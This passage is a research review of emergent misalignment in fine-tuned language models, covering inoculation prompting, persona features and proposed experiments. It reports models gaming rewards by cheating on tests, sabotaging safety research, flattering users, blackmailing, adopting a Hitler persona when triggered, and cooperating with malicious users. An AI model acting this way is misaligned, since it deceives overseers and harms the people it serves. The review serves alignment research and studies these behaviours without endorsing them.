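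That looks rather like restoring a model's sense of who it is, but the feature may instead represent a helpful, neutral way of writing that chat training later attached to the assistant. In web text, it responds to instructions and explanations, many of them for consumers. Vetter and colleagues got a similar result in Llama, where strengthening a feature for claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers from 23% to under 2%. But the hedging feature in Gemma 2 worked about as well, though it has no obvious connection with identity.

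OpenAI also reports that weakening many of the features that restore good conduct does little harm in the original model, whereas adjusting the toxic persona feature can make conduct better or worse. Losing the assistant's usual character therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model malicious unless a bad character also takes over, as the persona selection model would predict.

Reasoning models sometimes name that character. In their reinforcement learning experiments, Wang and colleagues read the reasoning that OpenAI's o3-mini wrote before each answer. The original model often referred to its role as ChatGPT. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes wrote that it was answering as a "bad boy persona" or as "AntiGPT". The model seems to have taken on a different character rather than concluded that ChatGPT is bad, though a model's written reasoning may not reflect what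 determines its answer.

On balance, these results favour character inference over self-description. The network has general representations of bad characters, and narrow training makes it more likely to use them when it writes as the assistant. None of the experiments isolates a representation of the form "I am malicious" and shows that it causes anything.

*The Assistant Axis* describes a direction that Ackerman and Panickssery found in earlier work. It becomes active when a model correctly recognizes its own writing, and steering with it makes the model claim or deny having written a text. Researchers could examine this direction because it concerns the model's identity more directly than a villain's voice does. None of these studies measured whether training on bad advice changes it, or whether changing it makes a model behave worse.

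## How the stated purpose of an act changes what training teaches

A bookkeeper who pads a claim because her manager threatened to sack her learns very little about her own character. If narrow training works the same way, training on the same bad output should change a model's general behavior less when the request gives an innocent reason for it. This happens on the usual tests, and no other result on language models fits the human theories as well. But the result also has a simpler explanation that doesn't involve judging anyone's character.

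### The same code for a security class

Betley and colleagues ran the first version of this test in their original study. They kept the insecure answers but rewrote the users' messages to ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as a teacher needing examples to show students. The reasons and the wording varied across the dataset. The resulting models almost never gave misaligned answers to the usual questions.

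Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that models trained on the classroom version still learned the narrow behaviour, writing insecure code about as often as models trained on the original. This makes the control more informative than Nadaf's intervention, which stopped the model from learning the bad advice as well as from generalising it.

Dubiński and colleagues later retested the control with seven GPT-4.1 models. The models again gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the team added a note to each question saying that the user was preparing class materials for legitimate purposes, the rate rose to 7.1%. Asked about gender roles with such a note, one model answered that women belong in the kitchen. The rate for models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note. GPT-4o trained on the classroom data reached only 0.3%,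 so the effect may be specific to some models.

### Inoculation prompting step by step

In October 2025 two teams published a general method based on the same idea, called inoculation prompting. It has four steps:

1. Take a set of training examples that teaches an unwanted trait, perhaps along with something useful.
2. Add an instruction to each example that requests or describes the unwanted trait, and leave the answers as they are.
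3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Remove the instruction and test the model.

Tan and colleagues first tried this on traits with no moral content. They trained a small Qwen model on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When every example included the instruction "You always respond in Spanish", the model answered new questions in capitalised English 75% of the time, although the training data contained no such answers. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model answered in ordinary Spanish 96% of the time. The test prompts for both figures included a request for concise answers. Without that request, the 75% figure fell to 35%.

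They then added the single instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training on three datasets that otherwise make GPT-4.1 broadly misaligned. The datasets were the insecure code, examples of an assistant gaming the scoring of harmless tasks, and examples of an assistant with odd tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. The instruction greatly reduced misalignment in all three cases, and the models trained on insecure code still wrote it when tested without the instruction.

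The content of the instruction mattered. A longer instruction saying that the model's code often has a subtle error also worked, but a nearly identical one that didn't mention the error did not. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports the same difference between inoculation and placebo instructions in three models with 6.9 billion weights each. Strong inoculation reduced their misaligned answers from about 7% to 0.2% or 0.3%.

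The second team's paper, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), studied narrower faults: code that passes only the visible test, flattery, toxic replies and a misleading shortcut in rating restaurant reviews. In the coding experiment, every training answer was a cheat. Yet with two of the four instructions tested, the trained model solved more problems properly than it had before training, presumably because it still learned to write and format code. Instructions on unrelated subjects, such as avoiding the language C#, did much worse.

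Wichers and colleagues also measured how strongly each instruction brought out the fault before any training. Instructions that brought it out more tended to inoculate better, with correlations of 0.57, 0.57, 0.69 and 0.90 in four comparisons.

### Permission to cheat in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model itself produces the bad act. It can learn reward hacking, which means scoring well by exploiting flaws in the task. For example, it might end a program before the tests run so that no test can fail.

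In November 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published the experiment in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks and then tried to sabotage safety research. The model also cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. According to Dubiński and colleagues, telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable reduced the broader misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model went on cheating. Anthropic has since started using the technique to train its commercial models.

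In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) reproduced both findings with Llama 3.3 70B and 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so that an honest solution would fail. Models that learned to cheat became more misaligned, but those that learned to do so under an inoculating instruction scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. One of the two instructions was to cheat because this would help the developers find weak spots, and it described cheating as "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". However, Jose and Stastny also cite a replication attempt in which researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from inoculation.

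### Misalignment tied to the instruction

Inoculated models can still behave very badly when given the instruction, or something like it, again. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 answers that match Hitler's biography without naming him, such as Wagner for favourite composer. The 90 answers had a distinctive format, and when the test used that format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time.

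The team then added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training. When tested without it, four of ten models never called themselves Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. With the instruction restored, the rate was close to 100%. Models also called themselves Hitler in a substantial share of answers when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

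Models trained on insecure code under the "malicious, evil" instruction showed a similar weakness. They gave misaligned answers when told to be "maximally truth-seeking", an instruction that had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

The problem may have been smaller in Anthropic's experiment because the model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tested both features on models trained to give wrong trivia answers, with the instruction restored for the test. GPT-4.1 was misaligned 11.6% of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6% after training on another model's. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% when the training examples included reasoning and 6.3% when the team had deleted it. But the rate was 18.4% in an earlier run on answers produced without reasoning, so most of the improvement did not depend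 on including the reasoning text in the training examples.

Other researchers are trying to remove the link. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) tests further training that teaches the model to give its ordinary answers even when the instruction is present. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues use the inoculating instruction only on examples that may show the bad trait. They pair clean examples with various other instructions, including some that tell the model to reject the inoculating one.

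### How far this resembles discounting in people

The classroom control and permission to cheat when the developers want to find flaws in their tests both look like discounting, but the resemblance weakens when the cue returns. If the bookkeeper discounts the claims she padded under threat, she may pad more of them when the manager threatens her again, but we wouldn't expect the sight of the manager to make her sexist. Yet a classroom note did roughly that to GPT-4.1. This suggests that training had taught the model something broadly bad and attached it to the classroom setting, whereas discounting implies that there was little to learn.

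The wording of the best-known inoculating instruction, "You are a malicious, evil assistant", is also hard to reconcile with the human theories. It offers no excuse, and according to labelling theory, calling a boy a delinquent makes him more likely to offend. If training taught the model to accept descriptions of itself, 6,000 examples that call it evil should have made it worse, but it became better behaved by default.

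Someone who favours the self-concept hypothesis could reply that the instruction gives the model a role to play, and an actor who plays a murderer because the script says so learns nothing about his own character. This reply is fair and fits the finding that fine-tuning a model to play historical figures barely changed what it treated as true. But it makes the hypothesis harder to test, because the instruction could then prevent a change in the model's character either by excusing the act or by making it part of a role.

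The misalignment that followed training on odd tastes is also hard to explain by self-condemnation, because liking bad recorder music is not wrong. Character inference can explain it if the network associates perverse tastes with perverse people.

### Why permission might work without a judgment of character

Tan and colleagues suggest that an inoculating instruction works by making the training answers less surprising. Fine-tuning changes a network in proportion to its errors. In the simplest case, a single number inside the network sets the odds that it will write insecure code. If p is the probability it gives to the insecure answer, one training example moves that number by an amount proportional to

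1 − p

Without an instruction, the model might give the trained output a probability p of 0.02, so the push from training, 1 − p, is 0.98. If an instruction raises p to 0.90, the push falls to 0.10. Because the instruction already makes the output likely, training puts less pressure on the model's default behavior. This calculation doesn't depend on whether the act is wrong or on what it implies about whoever does it.

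The Spanish experiment supports this reading, since nobody discounts speaking Spanish. An experiment by Tan and colleagues also supports it. They first taught a model that a character called Alice speaks German. The instruction "You are Alice" then prevented the effects of further training on German answers from spreading to another character, Bob. The same instruction did not prevent this in a model that had not been taught about Alice. Wichers and colleagues found correlations that also support this reading.

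However, some instructions work without making the bad answer likely before training. The instructions that Wichers and colleagues tried on one base model produced no cheating before training but still reduced it afterwards. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that instructions for bad medical advice and similar faults often don't produce the fault at first, perhaps because the model refuses.

In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) propose that the network may quickly learn to produce the bad answer whenever the instruction is present, leaving little error to drive a general change. They also argue that any constant feature of the training text can become such a cue, whatever it means. In their insecure-code experiment, one irrelevant instruction reduced misalignment significantly. When they replaced the single inoculating instruction with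 thousands of paraphrases, its benefit disappeared.

That is a serious problem for any account based on permission, because an excuse should still work when it is paraphrased. But Riché and Warncke used weaker models and a single training run per result, and irrelevant instructions did not suppress the trained traits in all of their experiments. The classroom control supports the permission account, since its wording varied and it still prevented misalignment on the usual questions. A simple cue also cannot explain why inoculated models keep writing insecure code without the instruction. Both processes probably contribute, in proportions that depend on the data.

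### Requests that condemn and excuses that do not request

The two readings come apart when an instruction separates the request from the excuse. Consider these two:

- A condemning request: "Add a security hole to this code, although it will betray the people who use it."
- An excuse without a request: "This code will run once on a disconnected machine, so security doesn't matter."

The spread could depend on what the act reveals about character, measured by how much more often a malicious assistant would write the insecure code than an ordinary one would. It could instead depend on surprise, measured by how likely the code was overall. The table shows an invented example in which the network initially assigns a 10% probability that the assistant is malicious.

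| Instruction | Malicious assistant writes insecure code | Ordinary assistant writes it | Overall chance before training | Probability of malice after one example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40% | 2% | 6% | 69% |
| Condemning request | 90% | 40% | 45% | 20% |
| Excuse without a request | 10% | 8% | 8% | 12% |
| Approving request | 90% | 90% | 90% | 10% |

If the character reading is right, the excuse should protect the model better than the condemning request does, because careless code on a disconnected machine is weak evidence of its writer's character. The surprise reading predicts the opposite, because the condemning request makes the insecure code far more likely. Both readings predict that an approving request works best, so the usual inoculation experiments can't distinguish them. A fair test would also have to measure how often each instruction produces the insecure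 code before training, since a condemnation may make the model refuse.

None of the studies discussed here has varied the request and the moral verdict separately, but three results come close.

In a study of flattery, Wichers and colleagues trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposes a correct answer to a maths problem and the assistant praises it. The trained model was less likely to agree with wrong answers later if the training prompts stated that the user's solution was correct. Prompts that told the model to say the user was correct worked poorly. This favours the character reading, since the statement gives an honest assistant a reason to agree. But changing "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to "Respond as if" removed much of the benefit, and such a small change in wording can hardly change the morality of the act. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails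 on Sycophancy* also found, on a rebuilt version of this task, that inoculated models rarely corrected the user's mistake.

Tan and colleagues told a model to love owls, had it write lists of random numbers, and then trained GPT-4.1 on the lists. GPT-4.1 then named the owl as its favourite animal 25% of the time, up from about 10%. Adding an instruction to love owls during training prevented the increase, and so did an instruction to hate them, but an instruction to love birds did not. The attitude in the instruction apparently mattered less than the mention of owls. This is evidence against the character reading, though a preference for owls is very different from malice.

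The most relevant result comes from Jose and Stastny, who tried to excuse cheating in advance. They trained Llama on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws, before letting it learn to cheat. The documents led the model to defend reward hacking in debate and to judge its own cheating more favourably than the original model did, even when the original was given one of the inoculating instructions.

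After learning to cheat, the model trained on documents that excused cheating was more misaligned than models trained without them. Its combined misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models across five runs. If the spread of misalignment depended on whether the model treated its cheating as wrong, the documents should have reduced it. But they had already made the model somewhat worse on a blackmail test before it learned to cheat, so the experiment does not test this cleanly. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened an existing link between cheating and misalignment.

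A second experiment used training documents saying that reward hackers tend to judge right and wrong by consequences. Learning to cheat then made the model reason that way about ethical questions much more often. Neither the documents nor the cheating had this effect alone. What an act teaches a model can therefore depend on what the model has learned about those who commit it, as character inference predicts. The effect did not require the model to approve or disapprove of itself.

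## Explanations that need no self-concept

Narrow training might make a model behave badly in general without changing how it represents itself. General badness may be easier to learn than narrow badness, or training may weaken the model's restraints or make the characters it can play less distinct. Much of the measured effect may also depend on how researchers word their questions. Some of these explanations are alternatives to the self-concept hypothesis, and others could describe the same process in different terms.

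### Why general badness may be easier to learn

Evans could explain why training permits a broad change, but not fully why training would favour one. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues offer a reason in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026). They showed that a model can learn to give bad advice in one subject only, if training also penalises changes to its answers on other subjects. They then compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning produces, using two measures:

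- Efficiency is how well the model predicts the training examples for a given amount of change to the network.
- Stability is how well those predictions hold up when the researchers disturb the change with random noise.

The general solution did better on both. *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* (Hao and Andrews, 2026) summarises the result by saying that the general solution consistently reached a lower prediction error on the narrow training data.

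An invented example shows how that could happen. Suppose one number in the network, *a*, makes advice worse on every subject, and another, *b*, cancels this effect outside medicine. Each unit of *a* adds 3 to the log-odds of a bad medical answer, while *b* has no effect on medical answers. The size of the total change is √(a² + b²), which training must keep to at most 1.

The general solution puts the whole change into *a*. If the bad answer starts at a probability of 50%, this raises it to 95%. The narrow solution has to split the change, with *a* and *b* both at 0.71, and raises it to only 89%. Also, because every training example is about medicine, nothing in training pushes *b* to change.

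Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a better-behaved solution without using a penalty. They trained a Qwen model on risky financial advice several times, varying how the step size changed during training. They wanted a run that fitted the training data at least as well as another but gave better answers elsewhere. They found none, and the differences between runs shrank as they sampled more answers. This is modest support, since all the runs may have reached similar solutions.

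The efficiency account also fits a result from Nadaf, who spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects. This produced more broad misalignment than the combined effects of training on each subject separately, even after allowing for the data's greater variety. One general change can cover all four subjects, which would otherwise need four narrow changes.

The timing is harder to explain. If general badness were the easiest way to learn the task, misalignment should appear as the model learns to write insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps during training. In the runs that ended in misalignment, the model had learned 93% of the coding task on average before any significant misalignment appeared. But in the training runs that Betley and colleagues tracked, insecure code and misaligned answers increased together, gradually and from early on.

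Part of the delay may occur because rare answers are hard to detect. Suppose training multiplies the odds of every kind of bad output by 76. Insecure code that started at 5% would rise to 80%, but misaligned answers that started at 0.01% would still be under 0.8%. Schreiber and Goldstein collected 720 answers from each model, so they could easily have missed a change that small.

There may also be more than one general solution. Li and colleagues extracted a misalignment direction from each of several fine-tuned copies of an OLMo model. The directions from the copies trained on bad medical and financial advice were similar (cosine 0.77), but the medical and insecure-code directions were essentially unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction instead increased them to 15.3%.

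The efficiency account is compatible with the self-concept hypothesis because it doesn't specify what the general solution is. In the example, *a* could be a tendency to give harmful advice or how malicious the assistant is. A malicious character might be easy to learn because pretraining has already built one, as the work on persona directions suggests. Efficiency would then explain why character inference produces such a broad change. But it gives no particular support to self-description, since the most efficient solution need not include any statement by the model about itself.

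### Whether training removes restraints

If narrow training damages what chat training added to the pretrained network, the model may go back to writing the sort of thing people write online.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* made this case in March 2025. It reports that GPT-4o fine-tuned on the original insecure code was more uninhibited than evil. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the model proposed compulsory kindness and a global network of "empathy centers". When a user said she was a Muslim woman and asked about God, the model replied as though it were a Muslim too. The paper compares the training to breaking the superego, Freud's term for the part of the mind that restrains impulses.

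If they were right, the fine-tuned model should sound more human. They collected 100 answers each from the original and fine-tuned models to prompts about religion and drunkenness, and had GPT-4o estimate the probability that a human had written each one. The fine-tuned model's answers scored much higher.

Evans replied that the authors had left out the most important comparison, training on secure code. That training also makes GPT-4o less coherent, so it might make the model sound more human too. The authors acknowledged that their hypothesis didn't explain why a model trained on secure code stays well behaved, or why training on numbers with bad associations, such as 666, can make a model misaligned.

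*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) provides better evidence. The study compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the pretrained network, the chat model, and the chat model after training on insecure code. One test measured how likely each version was to produce an answer expressing a wish to kill dangerous humans. The chat model assigned lower and lower probabilities as the answer became more unethical. The pretrained and insecure-code versions both assigned the answer a much higher probability, and their word-by-word probabilities were very similar.

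Giordani also examined the changes that individual training examples would make to the chat model. Examples of insecure code pushed the weights in a different, often nearly opposite, direction from examples that paired the same code with an educational request. This would explain why only the first kind erodes good behaviour. But Giordani subtracted an average from the measurements before comparing them. If that average covered both groups, the subtraction would tend to make them look opposed even when they had much in common. Nadaf compared the effects of the two kinds of example on a set of misaligned answers without subtracting an average, and found that they differed by only about 7%.

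Schreiber and Goldstein also report that models with better initial alignment deteriorated more, with a correlation of −0.60 that persisted after they controlled for size. Erosion would produce this pattern, although a well-behaved model also has more room to get worse.

The restraint account does not easily explain why models with few restraints also become misaligned. Betley and colleagues made pretrained-only models misaligned by training them on insecure code. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, leaving refusals out of its training data. This version misbehaved only in a few narrow areas before fine-tuning, but training on incorrect advice made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the version with safety training.

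The misaligned models also don't return to their pretrained state. Zhang and colleagues tested seven of them on 320 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers. Each model's average harmlessness score differed significantly from the pretrained model's, and the scores on individual questions correlated at only about 0.30.

The models' refusals also don't fit a general loss of restraint. In the original study, the insecure-code model still refused most harmful requests, unlike a jailbroken model. Rao and colleagues likewise found little effect on a standard jailbreaking test. In the eight models that Domingues and colleagues tested, training on bad data changed the refusal rate by no more than about six percentage points on average.

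If narrow training only removed a filter, the model would need no new view of the assistant, which would rule out the self-concept hypothesis. The evidence better fits a weaker version of this account, in which the assistant's usual character loses influence and a worse one gains it. This version is hard to distinguish from character inference. For example, OpenAI's finding that restoring a "helpful assistant" feature improves conduct fits both.

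### Whether the model loses track of its characters

If Costa and Vicente are right about persona-model collapse, harmful training damages a network's ability to tell characters apart. Some of a misaligned assistant's behavior would then come from the network portraying a character poorly rather than portraying a villain accurately.

Their role-play test covered GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models. In each role, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, each model answered 30 moral questions ten times, using numbers from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the original models with copies trained on secure or insecure code, and repeated the test on GPT-4o with a personality questionnaire.

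| GPT-4o's answers in character | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moral answers at either end of the scale | 19% | 48% | 73% |
| Personality answers at either end of the scale | 30% | 27% | 60% |
| Cases where one character's answers to the same moral question differed by at least 4 points | 0 of 3,000 | 2 of 3,000 | 109 of 3,000 |

Secure code didn't make the models' personality answers more extreme, which strengthens the case. All four models also became less consistent when answering the same question repeatedly in the same role. On Costa and Vicente's measure, consistency fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code. In two Qwen models, it fell by 38% to 47% after bad advice about medicine, finance or sport, and by 26% after good medical advice.

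Two controls make a general loss of ability a less likely explanation. None of the four models became detectably worse on a broad test of knowledge. The researchers also asked all three versions of GPT-4o to look up a letter in a table that matched letters to numbers, and to answer in the same format as the questionnaire. Each version was right 300 times out of 300.

Inside one of the Qwen models, Costa and Vicente measured how many independent patterns account for the differences between 1,000 characters. Their measure is

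(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where each λ is the amount of variation along one pattern. If ten patterns contribute equally, the result is 10. If one contributes 90% and the other nine share the rest, it is about 1.2. Shifting every character equally towards malice would leave the result unchanged.

In the last layer, the figure was 10.5% lower after training on insecure code than in the original model, a drop about 7 percentage points larger than the one after training on secure code. But averaged over all 94 layers, the two kinds of training differed by only half a percentage point. The researchers trained one model of each kind, so another run might give a different result.

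The behavioural evidence for collapse is also ambiguous. If a model no longer distinguishes a tour guide from a banker, the answers it gives as those characters should become more alike. But after training on insecure code, the characters' average answers differed from one another by 70% more than before. Costa and Vicente interpret this as a loss of nuance, with characters moving to opposite ends of the scale. That is plausible, but it would mean the model still distinguishes between characters, though coarsely.

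Damage to the characters also doesn't explain why the assistant becomes bad. One Qwen model was less coherent after training on secure code than after training on insecure code (46 against 51 out of 100), but it was much better aligned (82 against 61). Confusion alone might make a model unpredictable, but something else must cause it to recommend crimes.

Costa and Vicente accept that a shift towards worse characters may happen alongside the collapse, but a simple switch to a villain can't explain one of their results. When given no role to play, most of the models trained on insecure code still rated care and fairness as highly important, whereas the original models rated both low when playing toxic characters. The misaligned models gave high ratings to nearly everything, though, so this may reflect a tendency to choose high numbers more than any real concern for others.

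If the collapse is real, it makes self-description less plausible but doesn't rule it out. A self-concept, as defined earlier, has to be separable from the model's knowledge of other characters. The more training blurs the two, the less likely it is that a distinct representation of the assistant controls the model's behavior.

### How much depends on the prompt

In *Emergent misalignment as prompt sensitivity* (2025), Tim Wyse and colleagues found that asking insecure-code models to be evil reliably produced misaligned answers, while asking them to be helpful, harmless and honest often reduced misalignment. The original model and the secure-code model mostly lacked this sensitivity. The insecure-code models also rated the standard neutral questions as more misaligned than the other models did, and they gave more misaligned answers to the questions they rated most misaligned. Wyse and colleagues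 suggest that these models treat innocent questions as though the user had harmful intentions. If so, training may have changed how the model interprets the user without changing how it represents itself.

Li and colleagues argue more broadly that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation from the training data. They took 822 real chatbot prompts that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. Before the bad training, they measured how far the network's activity on each prompt was from its average activity on the training prompts. After training, the models gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. The correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, and −0.07 for the original models.

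The relation is probably weaker for individual prompts. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the network layer that gave the best result. For the three sets of bad advice, the closer prompts were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to misbehave. Open-endedness doesn't explain the result for insecure code, where closer prompts weren't more open-ended.

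Next, the team changed the format of the training data but kept its content. For example, they rewrote bad medical advice as computer functions and insecure code as answers to requests for advice. The code versions produced about half as much misalignment on average. The standard test questions look more like requests for advice than programming tasks, so some of the variation between datasets may reflect how closely they match the test.

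The subject of the question can have a similar effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the usual questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a question about being bored was set on a fishing trip instead of a road trip. A model trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good conversation could also still misbehave when the prompt resembled the code.

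Scoring can also exaggerate the effect. Hao and Andrews trained a small Qwen model on ordinary datasets, including one of short fiction. When a novice diver asked about testing scuba equipment in the ocean, the fiction-trained model gave a rambling, story-like reply that the usual scoring method counted as misaligned. The rate of answers scored as misaligned fell when Hao and Andrews told the scoring model what the training data had been and asked it to ignore style and subject matter carried over from it. Betley replied that the original study had excluded answers consisting of unrelated code.

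Rao and colleagues found a different artefact, which involved answer length. A Qwen model misaligned by financial advice seemed to recover after only 40 good examples, and then resisted a second round of bad training. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and once the researchers matched their lengths, they could misalign the model again.

But resemblance can't explain everything. Domingues and colleagues removed test questions on the same subject as the training data and still found more bad conduct in most models. For 12 of their 13 datasets, they also trained control models on the same prompts with good answers, and these controls showed almost no increase. The format was the same, so the harmful content of the answers must have mattered. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) report in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* that 90% of the misaligned answers from a model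 trained on dangerous sports advice were unrelated to sport.

The eight standard questions can also miss bad conduct. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions but discriminated more in a larger set of tests. Prompt sensitivity therefore helps to explain where and how often misalignment appears, but not why bad training data leads to so many kinds of bad conduct.

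Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is not a change of persona. They told four original models to be evil, or showed them eight evil answers first, and neither method reproduced the pattern in which prompts closer to the training data get worse answers. This is good evidence against a complete switch to one evil character. But an instruction to be evil accompanies every prompt, so there is little reason to expect its effect to fade with distance from that data. A character learned from examples could easily appear more often in settings like those examples. Dubiński and colleagues describe their models as having "conditional personas".

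This evidence does make it unlikely that the model has a settled view of itself that it applies everywhere. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, adding a few random tokens to the end of a question changed how evil the answers were, with a spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Someone who had concluded that she was a bad person wouldn't change her mind because of a few random characters at the end of a question. If the network instead selects a character anew for each answer, those tokens might well change which one it selects.

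## Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

A model that behaves worse and describes itself as worse may have started to write as a worse character, which would usually cause both changes. Or it may behave worse because of how it describes itself. Observation alone can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers have to change how a model represents itself while leaving its other training alone, or change its other training while leaving how it represents itself alone, and see how it behaves.

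Researchers have run parts of most of the six experiments proposed below, but nobody seems to have run any in full.

### What each experiment has to measure

All six could use bad medical advice, which causes misalignment more reliably than insecure code, and open models, whose training researchers can interrupt and alter. Each needs four measurements:

- Conduct: the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions that the researchers chose in advance.
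- The narrow task: how often the model gives bad medical advice.
- Self-description: the model's ratings of itself in several formats, and its ratings of "a typical AI assistant" on the same scales.
- Other characters: how well the model can still portray decent people and villains.

The experiment includes ratings of a typical assistant because *Strangers to Themselves* reports that models understate harmful behaviour when asked about themselves rather than a generic agent. A change in self-concept should change the gap between a model's ratings of itself and its ratings of a typical assistant.

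Each experiment also needs copies trained on good answers to the same medical questions, and researchers should check that this training is harmless. Domingues and colleagues found one harmful control, a Ministral model trained on secure code. It shifted by 0.275 on their combined measure of bad conduct, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090.

### The same advice from different speakers

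If a model learns about itself from what it does, it should matter whose words it is learning. In this experiment, every copy trains on the same harmful answers, but the user's message attributes them to different speakers:

- "Write what you told this patient last week."
- "Write what MedBot, another AI, told this patient last week."
- "Write what Dr Crane, a doctor in a novel, told this patient last week."

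The assistant's turn contains the same words each time. This avoids the problem with comparing web pages to chat answers, where the format changed along with the speaker.

The experiment would train a model to write harmful advice as its own, as another AI's, or as a fictional doctor's. Self-description predicts broad misalignment when the advice is the model's own and little in the other two versions. Character inference predicts that misalignment will be greatest for the model's own advice, lower for the other AI's and lowest for the doctor's, because another AI resembles the assistant more than a fictional doctor does. If training only weakens restraints, the speaker should hardly matter, since the model writes the same harmful text in every version.

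The attributions could also work as inoculating instructions do, by making the harmful answers less surprising. Before training, researchers should measure how likely the model is to produce each harmful answer under each attribution. They should also paraphrase the attributions and test the trained models with and without them.

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, ran a version with no moral content. They trained models on about 340 short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, all written to reflect one belief about the self, such as being incapable. They then used a questionnaire to test whether the models chose replies expressing that belief on kinds of question not covered in training.

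In a Llama model, the share of such choices rose by 22.0 percentage points when the sentences were the model's own replies and by 16.5 points when they were the thoughts of someone called Sam. In two other models, about 80% of the effect remained when the sentences were Sam's thoughts. Models trained on Sam's thoughts changed their judgements about Sam a little more than their judgements about themselves, and models trained on their own replies did the opposite. But judgements about Jordan, who never appeared in the training, changed by nearly as much.

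The speaker mattered, but most of what the models learned was not specific to themselves. Even the part that seemed to depend on the speaker may be due to format, which also differed between the presentations. The word "I" does not explain the difference, because sentences in a first-person "thought record" spread less than Sam's thoughts did.

### Self-descriptions without acts, and acts without self-descriptions

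Narrow training normally changes conduct and self-description together. A second experiment would train them separately, using two kinds of data: medical advice, which is either harmful or good, and several hundred statements by the assistant about its own character. Combining them gives these groups:

| | Negative self-descriptions | Positive self-descriptions | No self-descriptions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
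| Harmful advice | Both changes | Bad acts, good self-description | Ordinary emergent misalignment |
| Good advice | Good acts, bad self-description | Neither change | Ordinary control |

The negative statements could include sentences such as "I don't much care what happens to the people I advise", but must not include any actual bad advice. Hao and Ho had a second model check every training example for forbidden content, and the same method would work here.

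The experiment needs two further controls. One group should train on the same statements made about MedBot, to test whether any description of a bad AI is enough. Another should train on false but harmless statements about the assistant, such as "I was built in 1850", to test whether the model is learning only to say untrue things.

Self-description and character inference both predict that the negative statements alone will make conduct worse, in the second case because the statements are evidence about the assistant. The group that combines harmful advice with positive self-descriptions is more informative. If the models in that group still rate themselves well but become as misaligned as harmful advice usually makes them, a bad self-description can't be causing the misalignment. Some models already give harmful answers while describing themselves as well-behaved, but nobody assigned those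 self-descriptions at random.

Wu and colleagues found that negative beliefs about the self don't generally cause misalignment. Models trained to react as if they were worthless, unlovable or incapable gave misaligned answers at most 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% to 17.4% for models trained on data known to cause emergent misalignment. But the trained beliefs did affect related behavior. On factual questions that both versions could answer, models trained on the belief of being incapable said "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as often as those trained on the belief of being capable. The team had predicted this increase before testing and found it in all five sets of models.

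That is good evidence that training on first-person reactions can change conduct to fit the belief behind those reactions. We can learn little about morality from it, because a person can feel worthless and still be honest.

Tagade, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment*, ran an experiment closer to the moral version. They made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on unpopular tastes in art, collected its answers to questions about itself, and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on those answers. In scenarios where an AI could, for example, frame a colleague, the fresh copy was on average slightly more misaligned than the model that wrote the answers. The same procedure with answers from the original GPT-4.1 had no similar effect.

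This appears to support the hypothesis, but models can also pick up traits from text written by a closely related model, even when the text has nothing to do with the trait, as happened with the number lists and the owls. Tagade and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Researchers could test it by training one copy on self-descriptions rewritten by an unrelated model, and another on the misaligned model's writing about a topic such as gardening.

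The same team mixed self-reports into the training on unpopular tastes. With one self-report for every two other examples, the highest proportion, this reduced misalignment more than mixing in ordinary helpful conversation did. But such interventions worked less well for GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code, so the benefit may depend on the data.

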